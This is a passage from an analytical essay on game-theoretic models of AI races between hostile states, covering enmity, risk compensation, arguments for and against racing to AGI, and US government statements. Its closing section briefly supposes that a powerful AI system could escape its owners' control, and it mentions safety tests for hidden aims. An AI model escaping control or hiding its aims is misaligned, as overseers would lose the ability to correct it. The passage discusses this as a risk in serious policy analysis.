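At e = 0.9, the laggard stops waiting and deploys, even though its only available deployment has an 11% chance of causing the disaster and a 3% chance of winning. If it waits, it will very probably lose to the leader, and its expected loss is 0.88. The disaster would raise that loss by only 0.12, while a win would eliminate it. Deploying therefore adds about 0.013 to the expected loss through the risk of disaster (11% of 0.12) and subtracts about 0.026 through the chance of winning (3% of 0.88).

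At e = 0.5, the same calculation favors waiting instead. The laggard's expected loss from waiting is about 0.52, and the disaster would add another 0.48 to that loss. By gambling, the laggard would lose about 0.053 and gain only about 0.016.

If the very hostile laggard catches up, it can replace the 11% risk with a 1% risk and is much more likely to win. It also has an even chance of winning safely later. The total risk therefore falls from 41% to 7%.

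Better low-tech performance can partly make up for lower enmity, and vice versa, but Stafford and colleagues find that both have to be fairly high before the laggard gambles. A bitter enemy with no usable version of the technology therefore waits, as does a capable laggard that doesn't much mind losing. When low-tech performance is 14%, the laggard gambles once enmity (e) is above about 0.79. At 12%, its full deployment has only a 1% chance of winning, and it holds back until e reaches about 0.94.

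In this example, a laggard that catches up adds at most a few percentage points of risk, while a capable and desperate laggard that stays behind adds more than thirty points. The figures depend on the chosen values, but the laggard that the leader most wants to keep behind may be the most dangerous one to keep behind.

A reckless laggard also weakens the leader's incentive to hold back. At e = 0.9, if the laggard holds back, the leader's expected loss is about 0.09, and using its strongest version for one period doubles that to 0.18. If the laggard gambles, the leader's expected loss is about 0.51, and using the strongest version for one period raises it only to 0.54. The leader in this example still slightly prefers the weaker version.

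With other parameter values, the leader switches to full deployment. The strongest version is more likely to end the race at once, and because it takes effect first, the laggard can no longer cause the disaster if the leader wins. Each side's risk-taking can therefore give the other a reason to take more risk.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that states cut safety sharply when they learn that they are close in capability. The two results differ because states in their one-off model have to compete immediately, while tied rivals in the model discussed here can wait until they can win safely. So a close race is especially dangerous when neither side expects to have more time to make the technology safer.

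Another difference is whether a laggard can cause the disaster. In the most cautious equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh study in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the laggard always races at full speed until it catches up, while the leader slows down or stops. The laggard's racing adds no danger in their model, because the danger depends only on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge. That reasoning does not apply when a laggard can cause a disaster by deploying a crude version of a dangerous technology.

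Some experimental evidence suggests that people take more risks when they are behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), lagging players were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Stafford and colleagues also suggest, but do not test, that Russia's tactical nuclear weapons may be an example of a state basing its security on a riskier strategy because it fears falling behind.

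### Whether to help the laggard

The result suggests two ways other countries could make a race between hostile powers safer. They could help the laggard catch up, so that it can compete without being reckless, or help the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up.

Stafford and colleagues advise caution about both. Help that makes a hopeless laggard capable but leaves it behind the leader could move the race into its most dangerous state. They think it may be more effective to reduce enmity through institutions that build trust, or to use rewards and penalties to dissuade both sides from deploying the riskiest technologies. A leader could also share knowledge as part of a bargain. In Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022), the leader shares some discoveries in return for the laggard's promise not to pursue one kind of technology.

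If computer espionage makes technical secrets impossible to keep, two bitter rivals could end up with the same knowledge and take less risk than if one were behind. But stolen secrets could also make a harmless laggard capable. And a leader that expects to lose its secrets has a reason to deploy while it is still ahead.

### When safer technology makes the race more dangerous

Safety research can also change what the rivals choose to deploy. Risk compensation means acting more boldly because doing so has become safer. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which describes a related model by Trager, Stafford and others, gives seatbelts and bicycle helmets as examples. People who use them may take more risks, but usually not enough to cancel out the protection.

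Risk compensation differs from moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear the harm. In risk compensation, the state still suffers from any disaster it causes. It takes the bolder action only because that action is now less likely to cause one.

Stafford and colleagues show the effect with a race in which one state starts behind. The partial deployment risk is 5% and low-tech performance is 50%. Each state has a 25% chance of moving up a level each period, and deploying the level 2 technology settles the race 95% of the time. They vary the full deployment risk and compare enmity levels of 0.3 and 0.6.

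At e = 0.3, if full deployment carries a risk above about 20%, neither state deploys while one is behind. If the laggard catches up, both make only partial deployments. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard still waits, but the states deploy their strongest version if they are tied. The leader expects this and is keener to finish before the laggard catches up, so it starts making partial deployments immediately. Below about 17%, both states deploy the strongest version they have at every stage.

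Losing is worse at e = 0.6 than at e = 0.3, so the states give up their strongest versions only at a higher risk. When the full deployment risk is below about 31%, both states deploy their strongest versions at every stage. Above about 31%, the laggard waits and the leader deploys partially. Above about 34%, tied states also deploy only partially. Unlike at e = 0.3, the leader never stops deploying while it is ahead, even when the full deployment risk is close to its maximum. The table shows the total risk of disaster for these values.

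| Full deployment risk | Total risk at e = 0.3 | Total risk at e = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4% | 8% |
| 25% | 4% | 27% |
| 19% | 10% | 20% |
| 10% | 11% | 11% |

Suppose engineers reduce the full deployment risk from 25% to 10%. At e = 0.6, the total risk falls from 27% to 11%, because both states were already using their strongest versions, which are now safer. At e = 0.3, the same improvement raises the total risk from 4% to 11%, because the states had been avoiding their strongest versions and now use them.

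Safety improvements are therefore more likely to help when enmity is high, since very hostile states have less caution left to lose. The total risk at e = 0.6 is still never lower than at e = 0.3, so this is not an argument for hostility.

An improvement also has to be larger to reduce the total risk when the rivals are less hostile. If the full deployment risk starts at 40%, engineers have to bring it below about 8% to reduce the total at e = 0.6. At e = 0.3, they can't reduce the total in this example. Even if they bring the full deployment risk down almost to 5%, the lowest the model allows here, the total is just over 5%, compared with just under 4% when both states were too afraid of the strongest version to use it.

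Stafford and colleagues prove that a safety improvement can backfire in this way when the states are tied, if the partial deployment risk is low enough and low-tech performance is neither very high nor very low. Their calculations over a wide range of values indicate that it can also backfire when one state is behind.

It is much less certain how often a safety improvement would raise total risk in practice. Modeling Cooperation consider this highly unlikely. In the related model, total risk rises only if the improvement works at every level of performance and the winner of the race is determined in one particular way. They think it more plausible that competition would cancel out the benefit, so that companies deploy technology about as risky as before the breakthrough.

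The sharp reversals in the table are also partly due to the small number of choices. A state at level 2 has only two versions to choose from, so a slight improvement in safety can make it jump from the weaker version to the strongest. If it had many versions in between, it would probably move to a slightly more powerful one, and some of the safety gain might remain.

In both models, safety research helps most when states are already using the most powerful version they can build, because they can't respond to a safer design by deploying something stronger. Modeling Cooperation points out that a breakthrough might let them do so later by helping their researchers build more powerful systems.

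The kind of safety progress researchers make also matters. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that when safety knowledge advances faster in general, firms are more likely to be able to agree tacitly on a cautious pace, because a cautious firm gives up less speed. But making one dangerous version somewhat safer today makes it more attractive to use today. Even very fast safety progress doesn't rule out racing in their model, because each firm may still race if it expects the other to.

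Robotic weapons could be a case of risk compensation. Stafford and colleagues note that the major military powers had held back from fielding fully autonomous ones, partly because they feared that a machine acting without human approval would kill civilians or escalate a crisis by accident. If engineers made these weapons somewhat more reliable, governments might decide they were safe enough to use even though the remaining danger was still large. The same could happen with automated systems that recommend or order nuclear retaliation.

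One suggestion is that researchers should sometimes delay sharing safety results until they have made a powerful weapon much safer, or work on the safety of a less powerful substitute instead. That advice is hard to follow because researchers would need to know how hostile the rivals are and which versions the rivals would otherwise deploy. Withholding a result does harm if the rivals were going to use the powerful version anyway.

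### What the findings depend on

In the cases that Stafford and colleagues examine, greater enmity either raises the total risk or leaves it unchanged. The risk changes in jumps because states have only a few options. In the example with one state behind and low-tech performance of 14%, raising enmity, e, from 0.2 to 0.7 makes almost no difference, but raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 makes the laggard gamble. Diplomacy that reduced e from 0.9 to 0.7 would therefore prevent most of the danger, while a further reduction to 0.5 would achieve very little.

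Stafford and colleagues change several rules to see whether their main results hold. In one version, a disaster harms only the state that causes it, but a state may cut corners anyway to avoid losing. Safety improvements can still backfire, and a capable, hostile laggard remains more dangerous than a tied rival.

In another variant of the model, nobody reaches a fully safe level. Deploying the strongest version at level 3 is as likely to cause the disaster as deploying at lower levels, but more likely to win. Rivals therefore have less reason to wait, yet the results are much the same. When enmity and low-tech performance are both high, a race with a large gap is more dangerous than one with a small gap or none.

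The results also hold with more than two states. With three states, a race with one leader and two laggards is safest when enmity or low-tech performance is low, and a three-way tie is safest when both are high. In between, the safest race may have two leaders and one laggard. Additional rivals would probably make tied states less patient, since each would have a smaller chance of winning safely.

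All of these versions still assume that both states learn at the same fixed speed and that neither can speed up by spending more. Letting states spend more to learn faster could make early deployment more attractive, because a state that found the race ruinously expensive might risk deploying early just to end it. Stafford and colleagues doubt that this would happen often. They say it is hard to find a single historical case in which research alone, as opposed to building weapons or keeping armies, became too expensive for a state to sustain.

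They also assume that a state can win from any position. In a different kind of race, which ends only when one side is so far ahead that the other gives up, they expect the most corner-cutting around the point where the trailing state is deciding whether to quit.

In the model, each state also knows exactly how advanced its rival is. But during the missile race of the late 1950s, the United States badly overestimated Soviet progress. A state that wrongly believed it was behind might take as much risk as one that really was, and its rival might then take more risk in response.

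The assumption that e is below 1 also matters, because a state with e = 1 would accept any risk of disaster that raised its chance of winning. At lower values, fear of disaster restrains both sides, and it restrains them more when the disaster would be worse.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even an enormous shared disaster will not restrain states racing to build artificial general intelligence. He assumes that the race is already under way and that a state that waits will suffer from its rival's disaster as much as from its own. The size of the disaster then lowers the payoffs from deploying and waiting equally, so it does not affect the choice between them. As the disaster gets worse, there are more situations in which states deploy even though they themselves can expect a loss.

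The earlier rule for a careless rival shows how this can happen. A state gains by deploying when p < q × (r + (1 − r) × e). If the rival is certain to deploy, q is 1. If the rival is also exactly as likely to cause the disaster, r equals p, and the condition becomes

p < p + (1 − p) × e

This holds whenever e is above zero and the disaster is not certain. A worse disaster lowers e but never brings it to zero, so the state always deploys.

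In the model by Stafford and colleagues, tied rivals can be more careful because, if both wait, one will win safely. Waiting lowers the chance of disaster in this model, but not in Tan's, where the rival will deploy anyway. A government deciding which model fits its situation has to judge whether its rival would use the extra time to make the technology safer.

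## The case for accepting risk to stop a hostile rival winning

People who want their country to race usually expect the rival to go ahead whatever anyone else does, so they think a state should accept some danger of its own to get there first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) call this position AGI Racing in *Against racing to AGI*. A government that holds it refuses rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow the rival's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against the position, but they grant most of its assumptions first.

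### The argument

Supporters of racing believe that the first country to build AGI could gain a lasting lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a 2024 forecast that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage" and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who quote him, explain the reasoning. AGI systems could do most human work, so a country with many of them could do research and build weapons much faster than one without. If the systems could also speed up AI research, a small lead might quickly become a very large one, and the winner might then be strong enough to dominate the world. An authoritarian winner could abolish free elections in other countries and keep their people under surveillance, and nobody would be able to remove it.

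They also argue that one country's restraint would not stop another. Jay Clayton, the American director of national intelligence, rejected a pause in a television interview in September 2026, a few days before he took charge of a new White House task force on AI. According to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, he thought it unsound for the United States to back away while other countries kept developing the technology. If he is right, an American pause would leave the danger in place and give someone else control of the technology.

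The remaining claim is that the more careful state should reach powerful AI first. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports Clayton's argument that "being first will better enable us to address those risks". Researchers may also learn more about controlling powerful AI by working with powerful systems than with weak ones, and the powerful systems may be able to help with the research. If so, a country that slowed down would also slow its own safety work.

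Two executives, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, have also argued that a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI before authoritarian states do. Their companies stood to gain from the policies that followed from this argument. Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against 'Manhattan Project' race for AI superintelligence* (2025) reports that OpenAI, while lobbying for the right to train its models on copyrighted material, warned that the race would be "effectively over" without it. By September 2026 both men were calling for slower development.

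### Why losing would matter

Enmity (e) can come from several sources. A state may fear that the winner will attack or coerce it, or it may dislike how the winner would govern. It may care about its status, or rank among the powers. It may also mind the rival gaining more than it does, even if it gains too, which scholars of international relations call a concern for relative gains.

Aschenbrenner's warning combines fear of attack with dislike of the rival's regime. The investment firm a16z emphasized the regime more, writing that China sees AI as "a mechanism for authoritarian population control, full stop". David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, was more concerned with America's rank, saying that the United States had to win "to remain the leading economic and military power" (Crowdfund Insider, *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, 2025).

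A leader can badly want to win without disliking the rival much. On 13 September 2026, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins". Anews' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026) reports that in the same conversation he said he had a great relationship with President Xi and that China had treated the United States very fairly in recent years.

What might reduce hostility between rivals depends on its cause. A state that fears attack will mind less about losing the race if it can still defend itself afterwards. Sharing the profits from AI would help if a state worries that its rival will gain more than it does, but would do little for a state that fears invasion. Status is the hardest to share because only one country can be first.

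Concern for relative gains can raise enmity a great deal. Suppose winning a race is worth 10 units, losing it is worth 4, and a disaster is worth −50 to each state. For a state that considers only its own results, losing is 6 units worse than winning and the disaster is 60 units worse, so e is 6/60, or 0.1. Now suppose the state also adds any lead it has over its rival and subtracts any lead the rival has. Winning is then worth 16, losing −2 and the disaster still −50, so e rises to 18/66, or about 0.27.

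A state that cared only about the gap between itself and its rival would value winning at 6, losing at −6 and the disaster at 0, because the disaster leaves the two countries equal. Its e would therefore be 2. It would rather see both countries ruined than gain less than its rival, even though losing would leave it better off than it is today.

### If the rival is certain to deploy

The claim that restraint doesn't stop the rival fits into the earlier rule for a careless rival. If the rival is certain to deploy when the state waits, q is 1, and the state gains by deploying first whenever its own disaster risk p satisfies

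p < r + (1 − r) × e

Here r is again the chance that the rival's deployment causes the disaster. The table gives the highest risk that the state will accept.

| Rival's disaster risk | e = 0 | e = 0.1 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 20% | 28% | 60% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 55% | 75% | 95% |

Doubts about whether a rival will be careful matter most when hostility is low. Two governments could settle all their political quarrels and still race if each thought the other was careless and certain to deploy the technology.

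The rule also allows a state to deploy first when its version is much riskier than its rival's. If p is lower than r, deploying first makes the disaster less likely, and even a country that doesn't care who wins should welcome it. But when r is 20% and e is 0.5, the state also gains from deploying a version with a 50% risk, which makes the disaster two and a half times as likely as if it had let its rival deploy.

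Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish between racing being in a nation's interest and racing being morally right. They argue that racing is morally right only if the nation's victory would be much better for the world. Between 20% and 60% in this example, the racing state is protecting itself at everyone else's expense, unless the rest of the world also has a strong preference about who wins.

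### When defeat seems worse than disaster

The models by Armstrong, Emery-Xu, Stafford and their colleagues leave out enmity above 1, where a state prefers shared ruin to its rival's victory. If such a state is certain that its rival will deploy and might succeed, its calculated risk limit exceeds 100%, so it would deploy even if it knew that doing so would cause the disaster.

A state with e above 1 would still prefer to win safely, so it sometimes limits the risk it takes. If e is 1.2 and there is an even chance that a perfectly careful rival will win, it accepts a risk of disaster of up to 60%. A state with e below 1 takes more risk when its rival is careless, but a state with e above 1 takes less, because it considers the rival's accident less bad than the rival's safe victory. At e = 1.5 and q = 0.5, the most risk it accepts falls from 75% against a perfectly careful rival to 70% against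 one with a 20% disaster risk.

Such a state also has a reason to make the rival's technology less safe, for example by hiding a known flaw or sabotaging safeguards, and less reason to be careful itself. In the races Emery-Xu and colleagues study where both sides' precautions count equally, the weight a state puts on its own safety has halved by e = 1. Extending their payoffs reduces it to 40% at e = 1.2 and to zero at e = 2, where the state has no reason to take precautions.

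Excluding these cases limits the models to accidental disasters. They leave out a government that would cause the disaster on purpose, or threaten to unless its rival stopped. A state with e below 1 can make the same threat, but only as a bluff.

It is hard to show that any government has preferred ruin to defeat. Nuclear deterrence rests on a threat to destroy the enemy even if that brings one's own destruction, but governments make the threat so that they won't have to carry it out. Fidel Castro may have come close during the Cuban Missile Crisis, when he wrote to Khrushchev urging a nuclear strike on the United States if the Americans invaded to occupy Cuba. But he may have believed such an invasion would lead to nuclear war anyway, in which case the letter does not show that he preferred ruin to defeat.

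The nearest statement in the AI debate is from a16z, which called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". But a16z is a venture capital firm, not a government, and it may have meant that this risk is the most likely rather than the most harmful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that human extinction might be much worse than a rival's dominance. If the disaster would kill everyone, a government with e above 1 would have to prefer the death of everyone, including its own people, to a rival's victory.

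### What the American government has said

Trump's statement at the start of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), whose full title begins "Winning the Race", describes keeping "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" as a national security imperative for the United States. He does not say there how much danger the country should accept to achieve that aim.

The defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, was more explicit. In its AI strategy of 9 January, it told senior officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). Alignment usually means that an AI system acts as its designers and users intend, but the strategy doesn't define the term. The Secretary of War wanted the newest commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release.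 He also ordered officials to remove "blockers" in several areas, including testing and certification, and created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law.

This policy of corner-cutting concerns the military use of AI, not the decision to build superintelligence. Many failures of an imperfectly aligned system would hurt American troops or nearby civilians without becoming a shared disaster. The danger would be shared if, for example, a faulty battle-management system led two nuclear powers into a wider war. The strategy covers such systems, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. The Secretary also told officials to judge trade-offs "as if we were at war", which in effect asks them to apply a wartime level of enmity in peacetime. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that the US Navy has since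 adopted the same trade-off between speed and alignment in its own strategy.

Trump spoke against slowing down several times in September 2026. On 12 September Amodei called on the industry to slow AI development so that safety measures could catch up. Trump answered the next day that winning would help deal with the risks, and that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). The Indian Express' *Who is Jay Clayton* quotes a post announcing plans for an AI adviser, in which Trump promised not to "in any way hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that on 26 September he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and compared fears about AI to "hoaxes" such as global warming.

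He has accepted some precautions. On 29 September he and the leaders of several AI companies signed an accord on internal and external reviews of the technology, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) reports that at a summit in Shenzhen in November he said AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

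It is hard to tell from these remarks how much risk Trump would accept, because he mostly denies that the risk is large. If p is close to zero, deploying passes the test at almost any level of enmity. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) also describes him and his allies as finding the warnings overblown or self-serving. Clayton comes closer to the argument for racing, since he acknowledges risks and thinks coming second would increase them.

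Trump has also said that the United States is leading China "by a lot". If that is true, a short delay should do little harm. With r = 20% and e = 0.5, if there were only a 10% chance that China would deploy first while the United States waited, the highest acceptable risk would be 6% instead of 60%. Trump could reply that a pause would soon use up the lead, but he would then need to say how long the lead and the pause are.

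Critics outside government have also challenged the idea of a ban. In October 2025, a group of scientists and public figures published an open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus and strong public support (Nolan, 2025). The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, responded within days with *AI Ban Backers Risk Freezing Progress* (2025). As the title suggests, part of its case was that a ban could slow progress, an objection that would apply even if the United States had no rival.

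*Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (Castro, 2025) adds that a ban would weaken national security. Castro also calls the danger speculative and prefers to manage risks through audits and incident monitoring. A reader who shares all his fears about China but thinks a disaster is likely could still reject his conclusion.

### When both governments reason this way

The argument for racing applies to other states as well as the United States. A Chinese official who fears American dominance and doubts American caution can use it to conclude that China should race.

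If both do so, each side's suspicion can increase the other's. Suppose each state has e = 0.5 and starts by putting the other's disaster risk at 20%. Each will then accept a risk of up to 60%. If each realises this and assumes the worst, it puts the other's risk at 60%, and its own limit rises to 80%. Repeating this reasoning raises the limit to 90%. The actual danger depends on the technology and may be much lower than these limits, but soon almost no level of danger would make either side stop.

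Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to have in mind. A state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both do and 0 if only the rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. The authors then lower two of the payoffs. The payoff for mutual racing falls from 2 to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 3 because winning may bring less than supporters expect. They ask readers to focus on the order of the numbers, not their exact size.

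These changes alone do not defeat the case for racing. If the rival holds back, the state now gets 3 whether it races or not. If the rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So racing is never worse and is sometimes better. If racing while the rival held back were worth slightly less than 3, the result would be a trust game, and a state that expected its rival to hold back should hold back too.

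The case against racing therefore depends heavily on whether a state can influence its rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless. They think such certainty is unrealistic and that holding back makes a rival substantially less likely to race. If waiting lowers the chance that the rival deploys from 100% to 50%, the highest acceptable risk in the example with r = 20% falls from 28% to 14% at e = 0.1, and from 60% to 30% at e = 0.5.

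They also judged in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, partly because governments were investing little and there was little public sign that China was pursuing one. That judgement needs regular checking, because a government can change its policy much faster than anyone can build AGI.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that if nations can't cooperate and AGI would bring dominance, racing may be one of the few ways a nation can protect itself. They favour agreements backed by inspections and penalties, so that a state doesn't have to rely on its rival's goodwill. Supporters of racing can reasonably ask what a state should do until such an agreement exists.

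### Whether the winner would be careful

A state that would be more careful than its rival if it took its time may lose that advantage by racing. Suppose the United States has a 10% risk of causing the disaster at its own pace and a 25% risk if it hurries to get there first, while its rival has a 20% risk. At e = 0.1, deploying first would still serve US interests, because 25% is below the 28% limit, but the world would be safer if the rival won.

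The defence department's strategy is evidence for this concern, because it lists testing among the possible obstacles to speed. That weakens the government's claim to be the careful one. It could still be more careful than its rival, but finding out would require comparing p and r.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also answer the claim that safety research needs the most advanced systems. If a race doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it. Much safety research also consists of testing for dangerous abilities or hidden aims. Such tests are useful only if the developer can stop when they reveal a problem, and a developer in a close race may feel unable to stop.

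A state that wins the race may not be safe even if its AI does exactly what the state intends. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list several other routes to catastrophe, including a frightened rival starting a preventive war and people gradually handing over so much power to AI that they can't take it back. Technical safety research alone won't prevent these. Societies also need time to pass laws and adjust their institutions, and a race takes that time away.

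In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time may be a long period before AGI in which each side is unsure what the other can do, and that a faster and more transparent race could shorten it. Miles Brundage, by contrast, argues that companies are already cutting corners under competitive pressure and that the consequences will get worse as AI becomes more capable. Kreps's argument depends on transparency, but racing developers have strong reasons to keep their research secret.

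### How large and lasting the advantage would be

A country might build AGI first and still not dominate anyone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that very advanced AI could overwhelm a country using today's systems but give little advantage over one only a step behind. The winner might need to be many steps ahead to have a decisive lead, and rivals can prevent that by training their own models on the leading model's answers to copy its abilities, or by stealing the model itself. AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 means a company can keep out the most capable states.

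Military power also depends on how many weapons a country has, and the factories that make them take time to build. AI that rapidly improved itself could still produce a very large lead, as supporters of racing expect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such progress would also make the leading country more likely to lose control of its own systems.

A rival may also refuse to accept defeat. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and two co-authors objected to a proposal for an American crash programme because it "assumes that rivals will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide". They expect a threatened state to sabotage the leading project. According to Semafor, experts at RAND, a research organisation, doubted that sabotage would work reliably, because cloud computing leaves no single site to attack and rivals would struggle to tell how far a project had got.

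Nuclear weapons also limit the advantage. James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI would not let a country safely invade a rival with a well-protected nuclear force, because the invader could not be sure of destroying every missile in a first strike or stopping the rest. If he is right, a nuclear-armed country that loses the race has less reason to fear conquest, though it might still lose markets, allies and status. Countries without nuclear weapons would not have this protection. Leaders would also have to believe Fearon's argument, because e depends on what they expect to happen.

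A smaller advantage lowers enmity, but this can reduce the risk a state will accept only so far. If r is 20% and the rival is certain to deploy, the highest acceptable risk can't fall below 20%, however little the state minds losing.

Going first justifies less risk if it might not stop the rival. Suppose the rival still has a 50% chance of deploying after a safe first deployment, with the same risk and the same chance of winning as before. The highest acceptable risk then drops from 60% to about 43% at e = 0.5, and from 28% to about 16% at e = 0.1. At e = 0.1, the state should go first only if its own version is safer than its rival's, because deploying may add to the rival's risk of disaster rather than replace it.

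## The case that a shared disaster restrains hostile states

A government can refuse to race for entirely selfish reasons. If the shared disaster would be much worse for it than the rival's victory, racing may expose it to more harm than it prevents. People who hold this view expect each government to hold back once it sees how bad the disaster would be, even if the states remain enemies.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes the physicist Arthur Compton on the fear that the first atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere. He thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Compton was not indifferent to the Nazis, since he was helping to build a bomb for use against them, but his e was close to zero because he compared their victory with the death of everyone.

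### A choice between racing and pausing

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to argue that a pause can serve a state's own interest. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the October 2025 letter calling for a ban on superintelligence. A third, Leonard Dung, co-wrote *Against racing to AGI*.

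In the model, two states compete to build superintelligence, and each chooses once whether to race or pause. A state that races has a 15% chance of causing the disaster if it wins. A state that pauses takes full precautions, which slow it down but eliminate that risk if it wins. A state that pauses can still win, and if both pause, one of them will.

A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W and the disaster −C. The winner's advantage, W, is 1 if the loser gets nothing and lower if the loser shares some of the benefits. The harm from the disaster, C, has no upper limit. At C = 3, the disaster would cancel out the value of three safe wins.

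The more capable state is more likely to win, but luck also matters. Roussel and colleagues call the amount of luck "technological uncertainty" and explain it as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence. But in their formulas someone always builds it, so the uncertainty works like the luck in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. An uncertainty of 0.1 is the same as a decisiveness of 10. With that much luck, a state that races beats an equally capable state that pauses about 82% of the time.

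If two equally capable states both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe win, which is worth W = 1. By racing while its rival pauses, a state could raise that chance to about 70%, but it would then have a 12% chance of causing the disaster, a loss of C. The two choices are equally good when C is about 1.6. Above that, neither state gains by breaking a mutual pause.

Pausing is much harder to justify when the rival races. A state that pauses has an 18% chance of a safe win and still faces a 12% chance that its rival causes the disaster. If it races too, its chance of a safe win rises to about 43%, while the total risk of disaster rises only to 15%. Pausing is better only if C is above about 8.9.

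| Equal rivals, uncertainty of 0.1 | W = 1 | W = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither gains by breaking a mutual pause | C above 1.6 | C above 0.8 |
| Pausing is best whatever the rival does | C above 8.9 | C above 5.9 |

At values between the top and bottom figures in each column, the states are in a trust game. At values smaller than the top figure, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both race even though both would prefer a mutual pause.

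### A worse disaster works like less hostility

Roussel and colleagues don't use enmity (e), but it follows from their payoffs by simple arithmetic. A safe loss is W below a safe win, and the disaster is 1 + C below it, so

e = W / (1 + C)

The four thresholds in the table correspond to only two values of e. A C of 1.6 at W = 1 and a C of 0.8 at W = 0.7 both give e = 0.39, and the two larger values of C both give e = 0.10. Equal rivals can keep a mutual pause if e is below about 0.39, and each should pause whatever the other does if e is below about 0.10.

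The match is exact apart from rounding. Every threshold in the paper's appendix has the form C > k × W − 1, where k depends on the capability gap, the amount of luck and the risk of racing. This is equivalent to e < 1/k, so hostility and the size of the disaster affect a state's choice only through their ratio.

Suppose two states start with W = 1 and C = 1, so that e is 0.5 and both race. Diplomats could halve the winner's advantage, W, to 0.5, perhaps by persuading each side that it would be safe after losing. Or scientists could convince both governments that C is really 3. Either change lowers e to 0.25 and turns the race into a trust game.

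People who want to race and people who want to pause can therefore accept the same model and disagree only about the size of e. Between equal rivals, a mutual pause is stable only if the disaster is at least about 2.6 times as bad as defeat, with both measured as losses from a safe win. A state should pause alone only if the disaster is at least about ten times as bad as defeat.

### When one state is ahead

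A gap in capability adds another outcome, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. The next table compares equal rivals with a pair whose leader has an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice. It uses the paper's formulas with the same amount of luck.

| Enmity | Equal rivals | One state well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| e = 0.5 | Both race | Both race |
| e = 0.3 | Trust game | Leader pauses, laggard races |
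| e = 0.15 | Trust game | Both pause |
| e = 0.05 | Both pause | Both pause |

At e = 0.3, pausing is worthwhile for the leader even if the laggard races. It lowers the leader's chance of winning from 88% to 62%, but cuts the total risk of disaster from 15% to about 6%. The laggard races because this raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. It would pause only if e were below about 0.22.

When one state has a clear lead, the laggard therefore needs a lower e to pause than either of two equal rivals would. But once e is low enough for the laggard, both states pause without having to trust each other, because the leader would pause anyway.

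Pausing is also more attractive when the outcome depends more on luck, since racing then does less to help a state win. If uncertainty doubles to 0.2, equal rivals can keep a mutual pause when e is at most about 0.57, and each should pause whatever the other does when e is at most about 0.32. Emery-Xu and colleagues found the same pattern when states could choose any level of safety.

### Why a race might be a trust game

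Supporters of racing assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. Katzke and Futerman grant both assumptions and argue that, if they are true, a race is extremely dangerous.

A rival that understood what it was about to lose might attack the leader's data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. The leader could avoid an attack if the rival didn't understand the technology, but then the rival would not be racing either. The leader could try to hide the project, but that would be very difficult at that scale. Or the rival might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody had time for safety.

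The leading state might also lose control of what it built. A system able to defeat the strongest armies would be just as dangerous to its owner if it escaped. Katzke and Futerman, like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, think the very fast progress needed for a decisive lead would make losing control more likely.

Even a controlled system could destroy the government that built it, because the company, project leader or security agency in charge would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country. An American victory might therefore end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

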